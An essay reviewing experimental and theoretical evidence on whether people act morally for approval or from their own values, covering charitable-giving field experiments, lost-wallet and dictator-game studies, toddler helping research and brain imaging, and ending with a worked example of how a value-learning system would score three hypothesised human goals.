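The effect of visibility was larger in a Costa Rican national park. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found in *Anonymity, Reciprocity, and Conformity* that visitors gave 25% more in front of the person collecting the money than in private.

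### Letting people avoid the fundraiser

Someone who gives at the door may care about the charity or may just find it hard to say no. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated these motives by giving people a chance to avoid being asked, much as the $9 exit did in the laboratory. Their solicitors visited 7,668 households near Chicago for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity in another state.

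Some households got no warning of the solicitor's visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob announcing the hour of the next day's visit. A third group got a flyer with a box they could check to tell the solicitor not to disturb them. One would expect people who enjoy giving to try to be home, or to mail a check if they can't, and people who give only under pressure to go out or check the box, and not to mail anything.

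Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this to about 37%, and the flyer with the box to about 32%. The plain flyer did not reduce the number of gifts, perhaps because it brought some willing donors to the door while others hid. The box made hiding easier. It reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital (from a baseline of 7%) and by 40% for the other charity (from 5%). Almost all the lost gifts were $10 or less.

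DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. If the flyer had made the charities look bad, large gifts should have fallen too. If people had wanted to give but disliked talking to solicitors, they could have donated by mail or online, but only one household in the whole experiment did so.

They also estimated how unpleasant it is to refuse. In their model, a person who opens the door chooses the gift *g* that maximizes

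(money left after giving) + *a* × *v*(*g*) − *s*(*g*).

Here *a* is how much the person cares about giving to the charity, and *v*(*g*) is the value of the gift, which grows more slowly as the gift gets larger. *s*(*g*) is the discomfort from social pressure. It is greatest for someone who gives nothing, falls steadily as the gift grows, and reaches zero at a gift the solicitor would consider adequate. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that giving nothing to the hospital felt as bad as losing $3.75, and giving nothing to the other charity felt as bad as losing $1.44.

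These sums are too small for pressure alone to produce much giving. Suppose the adequate gift is $10, so that each dollar toward it relieves 37.5 cents of discomfort. A person who doesn't care about the hospital gives nothing, because the relief is worth less than the dollar. A person who values each of the first few dollars to the hospital at 70 cents would not give without being asked, but will give at the door, since 70 cents plus 37.5 cents is more than a dollar. In this example, people give under pressure only if they already care a little about the hospital, which is how people with mixed goals would behave.

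The estimates are consistent with this picture. About three-quarters of the people solicited did not care about the charity at all, and about half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. However, *a* covers any pleasure in giving, including warm glow and prestige, so gifts from people who could easily have avoided the request are not necessarily evidence of the moral goal. The experiment also concerns small gifts to charities that people did not choose, and someone who hid from the solicitor may have been giving generously elsewhere.

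On average, a visit for the hospital left the household the equivalent of $1.10 worse off and raised only 24 cents after costs. A person can therefore choose to give and still wish that nobody had asked. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a working paper by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024, revised 2025), examines the general problem that people's choices are an unreliable guide to what makes them better off when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety.

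Public recognition can also hurt some people while it pleases others. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) developed a way to express in money what people gain or lose when others learn how well they did. They used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behavior, including field research with the YMCA. Recognition motivated people in every experiment, but those who performed well gained from it while those who performed badly lost. In *Replication Report*, Fries (2023) used the original data to reproduce the results of one of these experiments, in which students and online workers did a simple task. If people behave well to win approval, these results help explain why some would rather not have their conduct publicly compared with that of others.

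### Windfalls and misdelivered envelopes

Even in the most anonymous laboratory game, participants know that someone is studying them. In *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, Winking and Mizer (2013) arranged for people in a public place to receive unexpected money that they could share with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared anything, whereas almost two-thirds of dictators in laboratory versions give something. Sharing was much more common among people who were told beforehand that it was an experiment.

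In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Kurzban writes that, on this evidence, all laboratory giving happens because people know they are in an experiment, although he warns against relying too much on one study of one population. If he is right, generosity in dictator games mostly shows what people think researchers expect.

Guido Biele objected in a comment on Decision Science News that the two situations are not equivalent. A laboratory dictator hears about the other participant and the option of sharing, whereas a person with a windfall in the street sees only a stranger and may never think of sharing. Few moral codes require sharing a windfall, so someone who cares deeply about fairness could keep the money without violating any principle they profess.

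In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) studied a situation in which the other person had a much better claim to the money. Households in a Dutch city received a transparent envelope containing cash that seemed to be meant for someone else, and could keep it or pass it on. In three further experiments, Stoop changed the setting step by step until it was an ordinary laboratory game with students. The published version (Stoop, 2013) reports equally high levels of helpful behavior in all four experiments, whether or not people knew they were in one.

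Returning someone else's mail is a matter of honesty as well as generosity, which probably explains much of the difference from Winking and Mizer's result. But the same people do seem to behave well in both kinds of test. In two other studies, people who had shared money in a laboratory were more likely than those who had kept it all to return a misdirected letter containing €10 or 20 Swiss francs.

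### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty on a much larger scale in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities. The researchers then recorded whether the employee who accepted each wallet contacted its owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with a small sum, according to the University of Michigan. The rate rose to 72% for a larger sum, although the researchers tested that sum in only a few countries. In 38 of the 40 countries, employees were more likely to report wallets with money than empty ones. Neither ordinary people nor professional economists had predicted this.

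The approval-only goal doesn't easily explain the result, because the assistant was a stranger who was unlikely to come back, and an employee who kept the wallet could have blamed a colleague or claimed to have lost it. Maréchal's explanation, which is based on self-image rather than concern for the owner, is that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a larger sum would make this harder to avoid.

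The researchers could partly separate the two because only some wallets contained a key, which is useless to the finder but valuable to the owner. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that wallets with a key prompted more messages, which suggests that some employees were thinking about the owner's needs. An employee might also feel worse about themselves for keeping a stranger's key, but only if they believe they ought to care about strangers.

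The employees were observed to some degree. Ethics Unwrapped points out that the person handing over the wallet had apparently just done the honest thing, which may have encouraged the employee to do the same. Colleagues may also have been nearby. The study measured whether the employee emailed the owner, as Silicon Canals notes, so it did not confirm that every owner would have got the wallet and the money back. Most of the empty wallets produced no email, though writing one would have taken the employee only a few minutes.

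### Secret gifts and kidneys for strangers

Some people deliberately avoid credit. Chapman and colleagues, for example, found that about 29% of the GoFundMe donors they counted hid their names. A person who wanted only approval would have no reason to do this if the cause was popular and the gift respectable.

However, a donor who cares about approval may still have reasons to give anonymously. The gift may look small beside the others. A donor to a divisive cause, such as the 2018 campaign to raise money for a wall on the US border with Mexico, may expect more blame than praise. And a donor whose name doesn't appear on the page may still tell a spouse or a friend, who may think even better of someone who didn't want publicity. The best evidence against the approval theory would be a large gift to an admired cause that the donor never mentioned to anybody, but researchers can hardly ever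 observe such gifts because the donors keep them secret.

People who donate a kidney to a stranger have major surgery, take weeks to recover and run a small risk of dying, usually for someone they have never met. Anyone who wanted only admiration could get plenty of it by running a marathon for charity. But the donation is rarely secret, since family, friends and employers usually have to know about the operation. Some of them will admire it, so approval could still be part of the motive. These donors are a strong reason to doubt that everyone acts only for approval, but they are rare and reveal little about the motives of people who would never consider doing the same.

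### Ethics professors and their principles

If people's stated moral values guide their conduct, people with more demanding values should behave differently. Professors of ethics are a useful test because they think about moral questions for a living and often reach demanding conclusions. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust review studies, nearly all their own, that compare ethicists with other professors.

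In one study, 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments answered questions about eight matters, including voting, charity, organ donation and keeping in touch with their mothers. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal. Ethicists also expressed stricter views about giving to charity, but they did not behave significantly better than the other groups on any of the eight matters.

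The researchers checked some of the professors' answers by sending them emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists replied to 62% of them and professors outside philosophy to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails replied to 64.3% of these emails, according to BioEdge (2025). Spam filters may explain some of the missing replies, but the professors' descriptions of their own conduct were poor evidence of how they behaved.

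These results count against the idea that people simply work out what is right and then do it. Knowing that a professor condemned eating meat helped much less than expected in predicting whether the professor ate it. But the results don't show that the professors' stated values are insincere. A person can sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and still give in to habit or appetite, just as many smokers want to quit but keep smoking. With about 200 people in each group, the study could also have missed modest differences.

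The results don't particularly support the approval theory either. An ethicist who publishes an argument against eating meat and then orders a steak at a conference dinner risks looking like a hypocrite, so a desire for approval should also have pushed ethicists toward better conduct. An approval seeker might still profess strict principles, which takes little effort, while eating whatever the other guests eat. The findings are also consistent with people wanting to be about as good as those around them, since professors with similar colleagues would then behave similarly, whatever they concluded in their articles.

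Schwitzgebel and Rust also report that ethicists were no more or less likely than other professors to act on the values they expressed. Expertise in ethics thus seems to change what people say is right but not how closely they follow it. Professed principles may still influence conduct in every group, but comparing the groups can't show how much.

### Incomplete secrecy and chosen situations

Field researchers can make an act more or less visible, but they can rarely make it secret. The Michigan voters who got no letter still had families who might notice whether they went to the polls. The electric company knew which residents had signed up by code. Good conduct in the less visible condition therefore doesn't directly measure what people would do if nobody could ever find out.

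Researchers could try to estimate that from the trend, but they would need to know how visible people thought their acts were. Suppose people who got only the civic-duty letter thought there was a 30% chance that others would learn whether they had voted, and that turnout rises in a straight line with this perceived chance. If the letter with the neighbors' records raised the perceived chance to 90%, its extra 6.3 points of turnout imply that about 28% of people would vote if nobody could find out whether they had. If it raised the perceived chance only to 40%, which fits the turnout figures equally well, the estimate drops to about 13%.

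People also choose which situations they enter, so observing only those who take part can be misleading. In DellaVigna and colleagues' experiment, about 17% of the people who opened the door without warning gave to the hospital, compared with roughly 16% of those who opened it after an opt-out flyer. The flyer reduced the number of donors by more than a quarter, but it also kept away people who would have refused, so the proportion who gave hardly changed. Someone who watched only what happened on doorsteps would conclude that the flyer had made almost no difference.

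Observations of everyday life have the same problem. Someone who loves praise may join committees and chair charity dinners, where others can see their generosity, while someone who gives a tenth of their salary by bank transfer may avoid door-to-door fundraisers and seem selfish to their neighbors.

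## Evidence from children and the brain on where moral motives come from

Approval in childhood may teach people values that they later hold for their own sake. This account shares many predictions with the approval theory, such as that people enjoy praise and that their morals resemble those of the people around them. The two differ on what happens when approval stops, because only someone who holds the values for their own sake should keep acting on them. Studies of young children can show whether helping begins before a wish for approval does, and studies of the brain might show what people find rewarding about doing good.

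### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. A person who wants to deserve praise wants to be "the natural and proper object of praise", even if nobody ever praises them.

Smith pointed out that only vain people take much pleasure in praise for things they did not do, and that people who have acted well can take comfort in having done so even when nobody knows. Suppose Jordan's colleagues thank Jordan for a gift that came from someone else. If Jordan wants only approval, the thanks should be welcome, since Jordan did nothing to get them. Embarrassment would suggest that Jordan wants to deserve approval, though Jordan might also be embarrassed out of fear that the truth would come out.

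Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves by living with others. Someone who grew up alone, he argued, could no more think about their own character than about the beauty of their own face, because they would have no mirror. In company, people discover that others judge them and learn to see their own conduct as a fair and well-informed stranger would. Smith called this imagined stranger the impartial spectator. But he denied that the wish to deserve praise comes entirely from the wish for praise, since someone who wanted only praise would have reason merely to fake virtue and hide their vices.

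The impartial spectator is imagined, so a person who obeys it does not have the approval-only goal. Wanting to deserve praise is a wish to be a certain kind of person, which is a form of concern for self-image and isn't quite the moral goal either. It is a demanding form because the spectator knows all the facts. Players in dictator games who avoid finding out what their choice will cost someone else could not satisfy it.

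### Real and faked changes in values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and AI safety, has proposed a model in which communities reward people who display more of an admired virtue than average and punish those who display less. In this model, people respond partly by changing what they want (preference alteration) and partly by pretending in public that they have changed (preference falsification).

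Faking new values takes mental effort, while really adopting them takes time and money, because the person then acts on them in private as well. Wei Dai thinks people evolved to do both, in proportions that differ from person to person.

Suppose Jordan secretly gives $50 a year to foreign charities, then moves to a town where people admire such gifts. A few years later, Jordan gives $150 a year in secret and another $300 at public events. The extra $100 in secret is a sign that Jordan now cares more about people abroad. Jordan may give some or all of the $300 to win approval.

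In this model, people also have a separate budget for each moral concern, such as family or the world's poor, and social rewards determine the size of each budget. If a foreign charity finds a way to save twice as many lives per dollar, Jordan still gives $150 in secret. Someone who simply wanted to save lives would have a reason to move money to that charity from other causes.

One commenter replied that people's preferences change like this all the time. For example, a person who dislikes the smell of coffee can grow to like it. The commenter also described someone who watches whatever shows their coworkers watch, to have something to talk about. That person hasn't acquired a new taste and isn't pretending to have one, and will switch shows as soon as the coworkers do. Someone with the approval-only goal would treat honesty the same way.

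Wei Dai offered the model as a description and did not test it. It is mainly useful for showing that social pressure can make some people sincere and others insincere, and often produces both sincerity and insincerity in the same person.

### Why people learn from approval

Learning from other people's reactions is often safer and quicker than learning from results. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives the example of a child and a poisonous mushroom, where a scolding hurts but eating the mushroom could be fatal. A farmer who plants badly may not find out until the harvest fails, and could then blame the seed or the weather, whereas an experienced neighbor can object immediately. People who responded to approval would have picked up useful habits with less risk and delay, so evolution probably favored them.

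The argument relies on the teacher meaning well. A father has no reason to teach his child bad farming, but a rival might have one. The argument therefore works best for families and small groups whose members depend on one another.

According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, babies seek other people's attention within their first year and feel at least a little pride at approval and shame at disapproval. By three or four, children use flattery to win goodwill.

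However, reinforcement alone doesn't explain why a value would last. Animals tend to stop doing something once it no longer brings a reward, so if approval taught an adult to be honest, something else must keep the adult honest when no one is watching.

### Separate rewards for sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes doubted that the brain has a single concept of status. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes the brain as learning by reinforcement, as some AI systems do. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, send signals that mark events as good or bad, and Byrnes uses the word "reward" only for these signals. In his account, a person learns to desire something when they are thinking of it just before a reward arrives, and they then want it as an end in itself.

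Byrnes proposes that one of these circuits responds to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
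| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

If Jordan's friend recovers from an illness, the sympathy reward makes the news pleasant even if Jordan did nothing to help. If the friend thanks Jordan for visiting, the approval reward adds to the pleasure.

Sympathy alone would not make people reliably kind. Another person's pain is unpleasant to watch, and the easiest way to stop the discomfort may be to look away or start seeing the sufferer as an enemy. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, which brings an approval reward. If sympathy were the only motive, relieving a friend's pain should only end the helper's own distress. But people end up feeling better than they did before they noticed the pain, and Byrnes attributes the difference to approval.

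If Byrnes is right, most people have something like a mixed goal from birth. But the theory is speculative, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet found the groups of neurons it requires.

### Pride and guilt without an audience

To explain good conduct in private, Byrnes argues that a thought can trigger a reward. For example, you feel pleased when you realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, though nothing around you has changed.

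Byrnes explains this with the example of a spider. The brain can directly detect a large spider in view. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. So the circuits that produce rewards must also respond to the thought that a spider is nearby, because that thought resembles the sight of one.

In the same way, the approval reward is strongest when a friend looks at you with pleasure, and weaker when you imagine the friend could see you now. Byrnes identifies the pleasant version of this imagined response with pride. If Jordan returns a lost wallet and tells nobody, Jordan may briefly enjoy imagining an admired friend's reaction. If Jordan keeps the wallet, imagining the friend's disapproval hurts, which would account for at least some guilt. Knowing that the friend will never find out doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as a person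 sitting on a sealed box may stay anxious about the spider inside.

Byrnes guesses that many people imagine themselves through others' eyes thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. This would also shape their self-image. For example, someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will tend to regard whichever their friends admire as a true desire and the other as a bad habit.

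A person like this does not have the approval-only goal, because they act well without expecting any actual observer to approve. But their values are less independent than they feel. In Byrnes's theory, people unlearn a desire if it stops predicting rewards, so someone who came to admire liars would gradually find honesty less satisfying, even in private. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, so whom a person admires matters more than who is nearby.

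The theory risks explaining too much. For example, Byrnes suggests that people who save for a car are mostly enjoying immediate pride in their plan. One reader replied that a concept broad enough to cover this could cover many human actions, and asked what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. The complaint is fair, and critics make a similar one about status.

### How people start to punish rule-breakers

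Byrnes also uses the approval reward to explain why people enforce norms. If Jordan's friends admire honesty, they will associate Jordan with honesty when they hear Jordan criticize a liar.

Another reader pointed out that criticizing a liar shows you value honesty only if everyone already knows that people attack what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, people would have no reason to expect approval for punishing, so approval could keep punishment going but could not start it. Sympathy for victims might lead people to start punishing harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

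Byrnes replied with an account in two steps. First, people have conflicts that have nothing to do with approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's arguing for sushi makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry with her. Second, everyone learns from many such quarrels that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person does. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans, and Ella mocks them. Carol can get angry at Ella and expect Doris to notice that Carol is on her side.

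The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes has not worked out how a sister turns into an enemy. The reply also concedes the main point, because the first step relies on anger over a personal loss. *The Role of Social Reinforcement* suggests that norms of sharing began in a similar way. In a small band that hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat. The others get less, so they have reason to object whether or not anyone admires them for objecting.

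### Toddlers who help without a reward

If people help only to win approval or rewards, young children should help more when they get them. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested this with 36 German children. An adult at a desk kept dropping things, such as a pen, and failing to reach them. When children handed something back, the adult gave some of them a toy cube that worked a jingling machine, praised others, and carried on working without rewarding or praising the rest.

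After helping five times, each child entered a second phase in which the adult gave neither cubes nor praise, and the child had to leave an attractive musical toy to help. Children who had received cubes helped in 53% of trials, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received nothing.

Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers want to help for its own sake, and that material rewards weaken this motive by making helping seem like a way to get something. The result for praise is more relevant to the approval theory. After the praise stopped, children who had been praised for helping still helped about as often as children who had never been praised, whereas the theory predicts that they would help less. With only 12 children in each group, the study could have missed a modest drop. It also excluded 18 children who stayed with their parent or did not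 help often enough in the first phase, so its results apply to toddlers who were already willing to help.

Later work supports part of this finding. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) reports that rewards, but not praise, made three-year-olds less willing to share at a cost to themselves, and that the children weren't just retaliating against a partner who had stopped rewarding them. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata, 2024), a replication with four-year-olds, found that no rewarded child stopped helping altogether. This is a weak test of the original result, since only two of the 12 rewarded toddlers in the original study had stopped altogether.

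Rewards can also increase helping when children know about them in advance. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when told they would get something for it. A promised reward gives children another reason to help. An unexpected reward comes after they have helped, so it may instead change how they understand what they did.

Toddlers' help doesn't seem to depend on who can see it, either. In Warneken and Tomasello (2013), children helped about equally often whether a parent ordered them to help or was out of the room. Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016) went further in *Toddlers Help Anonymously* by hiding the child from the person who needed help.

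In the first experiment, 144 children aged 18 months could lift a handle to return a ball to an adult. Some children saw the adult drop the ball by accident while tidying up, while others saw the adult throw it in as part of a game. The adult was either friendly and visible, visible but inattentive, or an unfamiliar person behind a curtain.

| Situation | Friendly adult | Inattentive adult | Adult behind a curtain |
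|---|---|---|---|
| Adult needs help | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Adult is playing | 71% | 58% | 38% |

The curtain made no difference to how many children helped, although they had noticed it, since they cared about the adult's presence when they were playing. But behind the curtain, as many children returned the ball in the game as in the helping task, so some may have returned it just because they liked the handle.

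The second experiment, with 48 children, is better evidence. An adult arranged some toys, put one on the edge of the table and walked away. A hidden string then pulled that toy to the floor. If the adult had left the room after saying that the toy belonged in the arrangement, 75% of the children put it back, compared with 63% if the adult had stayed but was facing away. Only 25% put it back if the adult had left after saying that it didn't belong, so the children weren't simply tidying up.

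Hepach and colleagues describe this only as immediate anonymity. A parent was in the room, and a child might have hoped for praise later, but few 18-month-olds are likely to plan that far ahead.

### What toddlers' pupils reveal

A child may still help for the pleasure of being the one who helps. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tried to separate this motive from concern for the other person by measuring children's pupils, which widen with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal.

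Thirty-six two-year-olds watched an adult drop a crayon or a can and reach for it. In one group, the children were free to help, and 10 of 12 handed the object back. In the other two groups, parents held their children back. A second adult returned the object in one of these groups, and nobody did in the other. Afterwards, the children's pupils were about 11% wider than before if nobody had helped, but only 4% wider if either the child or the second adult had. If the children had wanted credit for helping, they should have stayed tense, with wider pupils, when the second adult helped instead.

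In *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) argued that wide pupils can't show that a child cares, because pupils also widen with surprise, attention and the effort of remembering something. Children might want to join in whatever an adult is doing, or to see an unfinished action completed, and either wish would produce the same result. In a related experiment, children's pupil size predicted how fast they picked up objects but not whether they picked up the ones the adult needed. In another, children who believed they had spilled water on an adult's things stayed aroused when somebody else handed over the towel. Pletti and colleagues also noted that nobody had directly replicated any of these results.

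In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) later found that children's arousal rose when they saw one adult respond wrongly to another's need, but not in a similar scene that involved no social need. This weighs against the idea that children just want to see actions completed.

The children's behavior in the towel experiment may be a sign of guilt, which was the original interpretation. A child who has caused damage wants to be the one to repair it, which is different from wanting the other person to be all right. Adults often feel the same, and this fits Byrnes's view that concern for others and concern about how one looks have separate sources.

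These objections weaken the claim that toddlers are altruists more than the claim that they aren't seeking approval. A child who hands back a crayon to join in wants company rather than a good reputation. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, propose that infants help before they care about others' welfare or think of helping as good, and call such acts "prealtruistic". In support of this view, *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that preschoolers, but not infants, helped the needier of two people more. Toddlers may therefore help without a goal of being moral or winning approval, and acquire both goals as they grow.

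### When children start to care about their reputation

By the age of five, children behave differently in front of others. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 children a sheet with spaces for five stickers. In a stealing task, each child got only four stickers, and the fifth was on a sheet meant for another child. In a helping task, each child got a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for another child who needed it. The experimenter then left the room, and each child was either alone or watched by a slightly older child.

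| | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children stole a sticker | 24% of trials | 4% |
| Children gave away the spare sticker | 11% | 28% |

The difference in stealing was statistically significant, but the difference in helping could be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues attribute the results to concern for reputation, because the watching child had no authority over the other child and the recipient was absent. But the watching child could still have told an adult, so fear of punishment may have played a part.

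Children who were alone did not take the other child's sticker in about three-quarters of trials. Some may have cared about the rule or the other child, but the experimenter was coming back and could have noticed the extra sticker. They gave much less often in private. If the difference in helping is real, the audience accounted for more than half of the gifts.

Fourteen chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a high-ranking male was watching. They gave another chimpanzee access to food in 34% of trials when watched and 36% when not, and took food away in 20% and 23%, respectively. The comparison with children is loose, because a chimpanzee that took food away couldn't eat it and so had no temptation to resist.

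Later studies find that children around the same age make more elaborate efforts to look good. *Being honest won't pay* describes an experiment in which five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated to another child how many they had shared. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* cites evidence that children cheat less, even when alone, if an adult has told them that they have a good reputation to maintain. But telling three- to five-year-olds that they had a reputation for being smart made them lie more in a guessing game. So approval can teach bad habits as well as good ones, depending on what adults praise.

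Concern for reputation may begin even earlier. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes, but this result needs repeating because such pictures have had unreliable effects on adults.

Hepach, Engelmann and Herrmann (2023), in *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping*, compared two- and five-year-olds directly. They used a depth-sensing camera to measure how upright the children stood after someone got help, since people stand taller when they feel good. Two-year-olds stood equally tall whether they or another person had helped. Five-year-olds stood taller when they had helped themselves, and in a second experiment with 59 five-year-olds, they stood taller after helping in front of an audience. This roughly fits the idea that children first enjoy seeing someone helped and later come to enjoy getting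 credit for it. Hepach and Daniel (2026), in *How developing prosocial motivations shape children's altruism*, argue that the order in which such motives develop matters for anyone trying to encourage children's altruism.

Most of these experiments come from one group of researchers in Leipzig who tested German children, so the results may not hold in other cultures. The experiments also cannot rule out that approval influenced toddlers' first helpful acts because, as Pletti and colleagues point out, adults encourage infants to join in household tasks long before researchers test them. Even if toddlers help without wanting credit, they may grow into adults who help mainly to get it.

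### Approval and money in the brain

In 2008, the psychologist Keise Izuma and his colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they won money in a simple gambling game and, in a separate task, saw flattering descriptions of themselves that they believed strangers had chosen. Money and approval activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards.

In a 2010 study by Izuma and colleagues, participants in a brain scanner decided whether to give money to real charities, sometimes while others watched. They gave more often when watched. Activity in the lower part of the striatum was high just before they donated in public and just before they kept the money in private. Izuma and colleagues interpreted the activity before public donations as the expected value of approval, and the activity before privately keeping the money as the value of money participants could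 keep without looking selfish.

These results are good evidence that people find approval rewarding, but they don't show that approval is the motive for good deeds. Choosing between money and praise requires comparing them, and the striatum may help by representing both on one scale. People could still want each for a different reason.

Inferring a motive from brain activity also requires knowing how often other motives produce the same activity. Suppose, for illustration, that the striatum responds in 90% of people who expect approval and in 80% of people who expect to see someone helped. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the response would raise the probability that approval was the motive from 50% to only about 53%. In 2007, William Harbaugh and colleagues found evidence of such overlap. Areas linked to reward, including the striatum, responded when a charity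 received money through a compulsory transfer, much like a tax. People don't earn admiration for a compulsory payment, so some seem to find the charity's gain rewarding in itself. The response was stronger when people gave voluntarily, which could reflect warm glow.

In 2011, Izuma and another group of colleagues tested adults with and without autism. Participants without autism gave more to charity when an observer was in the room, but autistic participants gave about the same amount either way. Both groups did better on an attention test when someone was watching, so the autistic participants were not ignoring the observer. They still donated, and since the observer didn't affect how much they gave, they probably weren't donating to win the observer's approval.

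The groups were small, and autistic people vary a great deal. Eilidh Cage and colleagues reported in 2013 that autistic adults can manage their reputations but are less inclined to do so. The two studies suggest that concern for reputation and willingness to give can vary separately, which would be surprising if generosity were only a way to gain approval.

### Acting appropriately without a fixed goal

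All these accounts assume that people want something and act to get it. Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues doubt this. In their 2024 theory of appropriateness, a person asks, usually without noticing, what someone like them does in a situation like this. They answer from memory and habit, much as a fluent speaker finishes a familiar sentence. Approval and disapproval train the habit, but the person need not be seeking approval or trying to avoid disapproval.

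Leibo and colleagues want a theory in which a person's preferences change with the conventions, norms and institutions around them, whereas economists usually take preferences as given and ask what the person will do. They distinguish a "thin" morality, which applies across cultures, from the "thick" morality of a particular culture, and argue that people can't easily tell the two apart by introspection. Someone may feel the same discomfort about stealing as about wearing pajamas to a funeral, because other people punish both.

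The theory explains why players in dictator games gave less when they could also take money or had earned the role of seller, because changing the situation changes what conduct seems normal. It also explains why people behave well in private, since they keep the habits they learned around others when they are alone.

One critic objected that values also depend on biology. Prenatal exposure to alcohol, for example, can make a person unusually short-tempered, though no society has a norm that such people should be angrier. Leibo's side replied that every theory leaves something out, and that theirs only has to be more useful than rational choice theory, which can't easily explain this case either. Biology matters more than that reply suggests, because children start helping before they have had much time to learn what is appropriate.

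A pure habit would also be too rigid to explain how people help. The toddlers in *Toddlers Help Anonymously* put back a fallen toy when the adult wanted it in place and mostly left it when the adult didn't. If they had only had a habit of picking things up, they would have put the toy back in both cases. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the children had learned a subtler habit, but the more closely a habit follows other people's needs, the harder it is to distinguish from a goal of meeting them.

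People who defy their own community are also hard to explain with these theories. Someone who hides a fugitive while the neighbors cheer the police does something almost nobody around them considers appropriate. Leibo and colleagues could say that the person is following the standards of a church, a book or a dead grandparent, and Byrnes thinks that most rebels take their norms from people they admire elsewhere. Either explanation may be true, but to test it a researcher would have to identify the source of the person's standards before the act.

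## What a value learner would infer

A system that learns what people want would have to judge their goals from a record of good conduct, some of it public and some private. Its conclusions would depend on how much private conduct it had seen, how it scored each goal, and what its designers assumed about how people's values show in their behavior.

### Scoring three goals on 200 choices

Suppose a learner has records of 200 choices in which someone could share money with a stranger. Other people could see 100 of these choices, and the person choosing shared in 60 of them. Nobody could see the other 100, and the person choosing shared in 45. These figures are invented, but the gap is about the size that Bradley and colleagues' average effect of observation implies.

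This learner treats each goal as a forecast of what people will choose. When someone makes a choice that a goal gave probability *p*, the learner adds −log₂ *p* bits to that goal's score. A 50% forecast adds 1 bit whether the person shares the money or keeps it. A forecast that people will share only 10% of the time adds 0.15 bits when someone keeps the money and 3.3 bits when someone shares it. The goal with the lowest total predicts best.

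| Goal | Forecast of sharing, observed | Forecast of sharing, secret | Cost of observed choices | Cost of secret choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 60% | 10% | 97 bits | 158 bits | 255 bits |
| Moral | 52.5% | 52.5% | 99 bits | 101 bits | 200 bits |
| Mixed | 60% | 45% | 97 bits | 99 bits | 196 bits |

The approval-only forecast of 10% for secret choices allows for mistakes and for people who doubt the secrecy. Under the moral goal, the forecast is the same for public and secret choices, because someone with that goal doesn't care who is watching.

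The learner then adds the length of each goal to that goal's total. If the approval-only goal is 30 bits shorter than the moral goal, its total is still 25 bits higher after all 200 choices. If observed and secret choices arrive in equal numbers, the approval-only total grows by about 0.55 bits more than the moral total per secret choice, so the two totals are equal after about 55 secret choices.

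If the learner had only the observed choices, the moral goal would also forecast 60%, since the learner would have seen no lower rate. All three goals would need 97 bits, so the learner would choose the shortest. The three would still need equal numbers of bits after another million observed choices.

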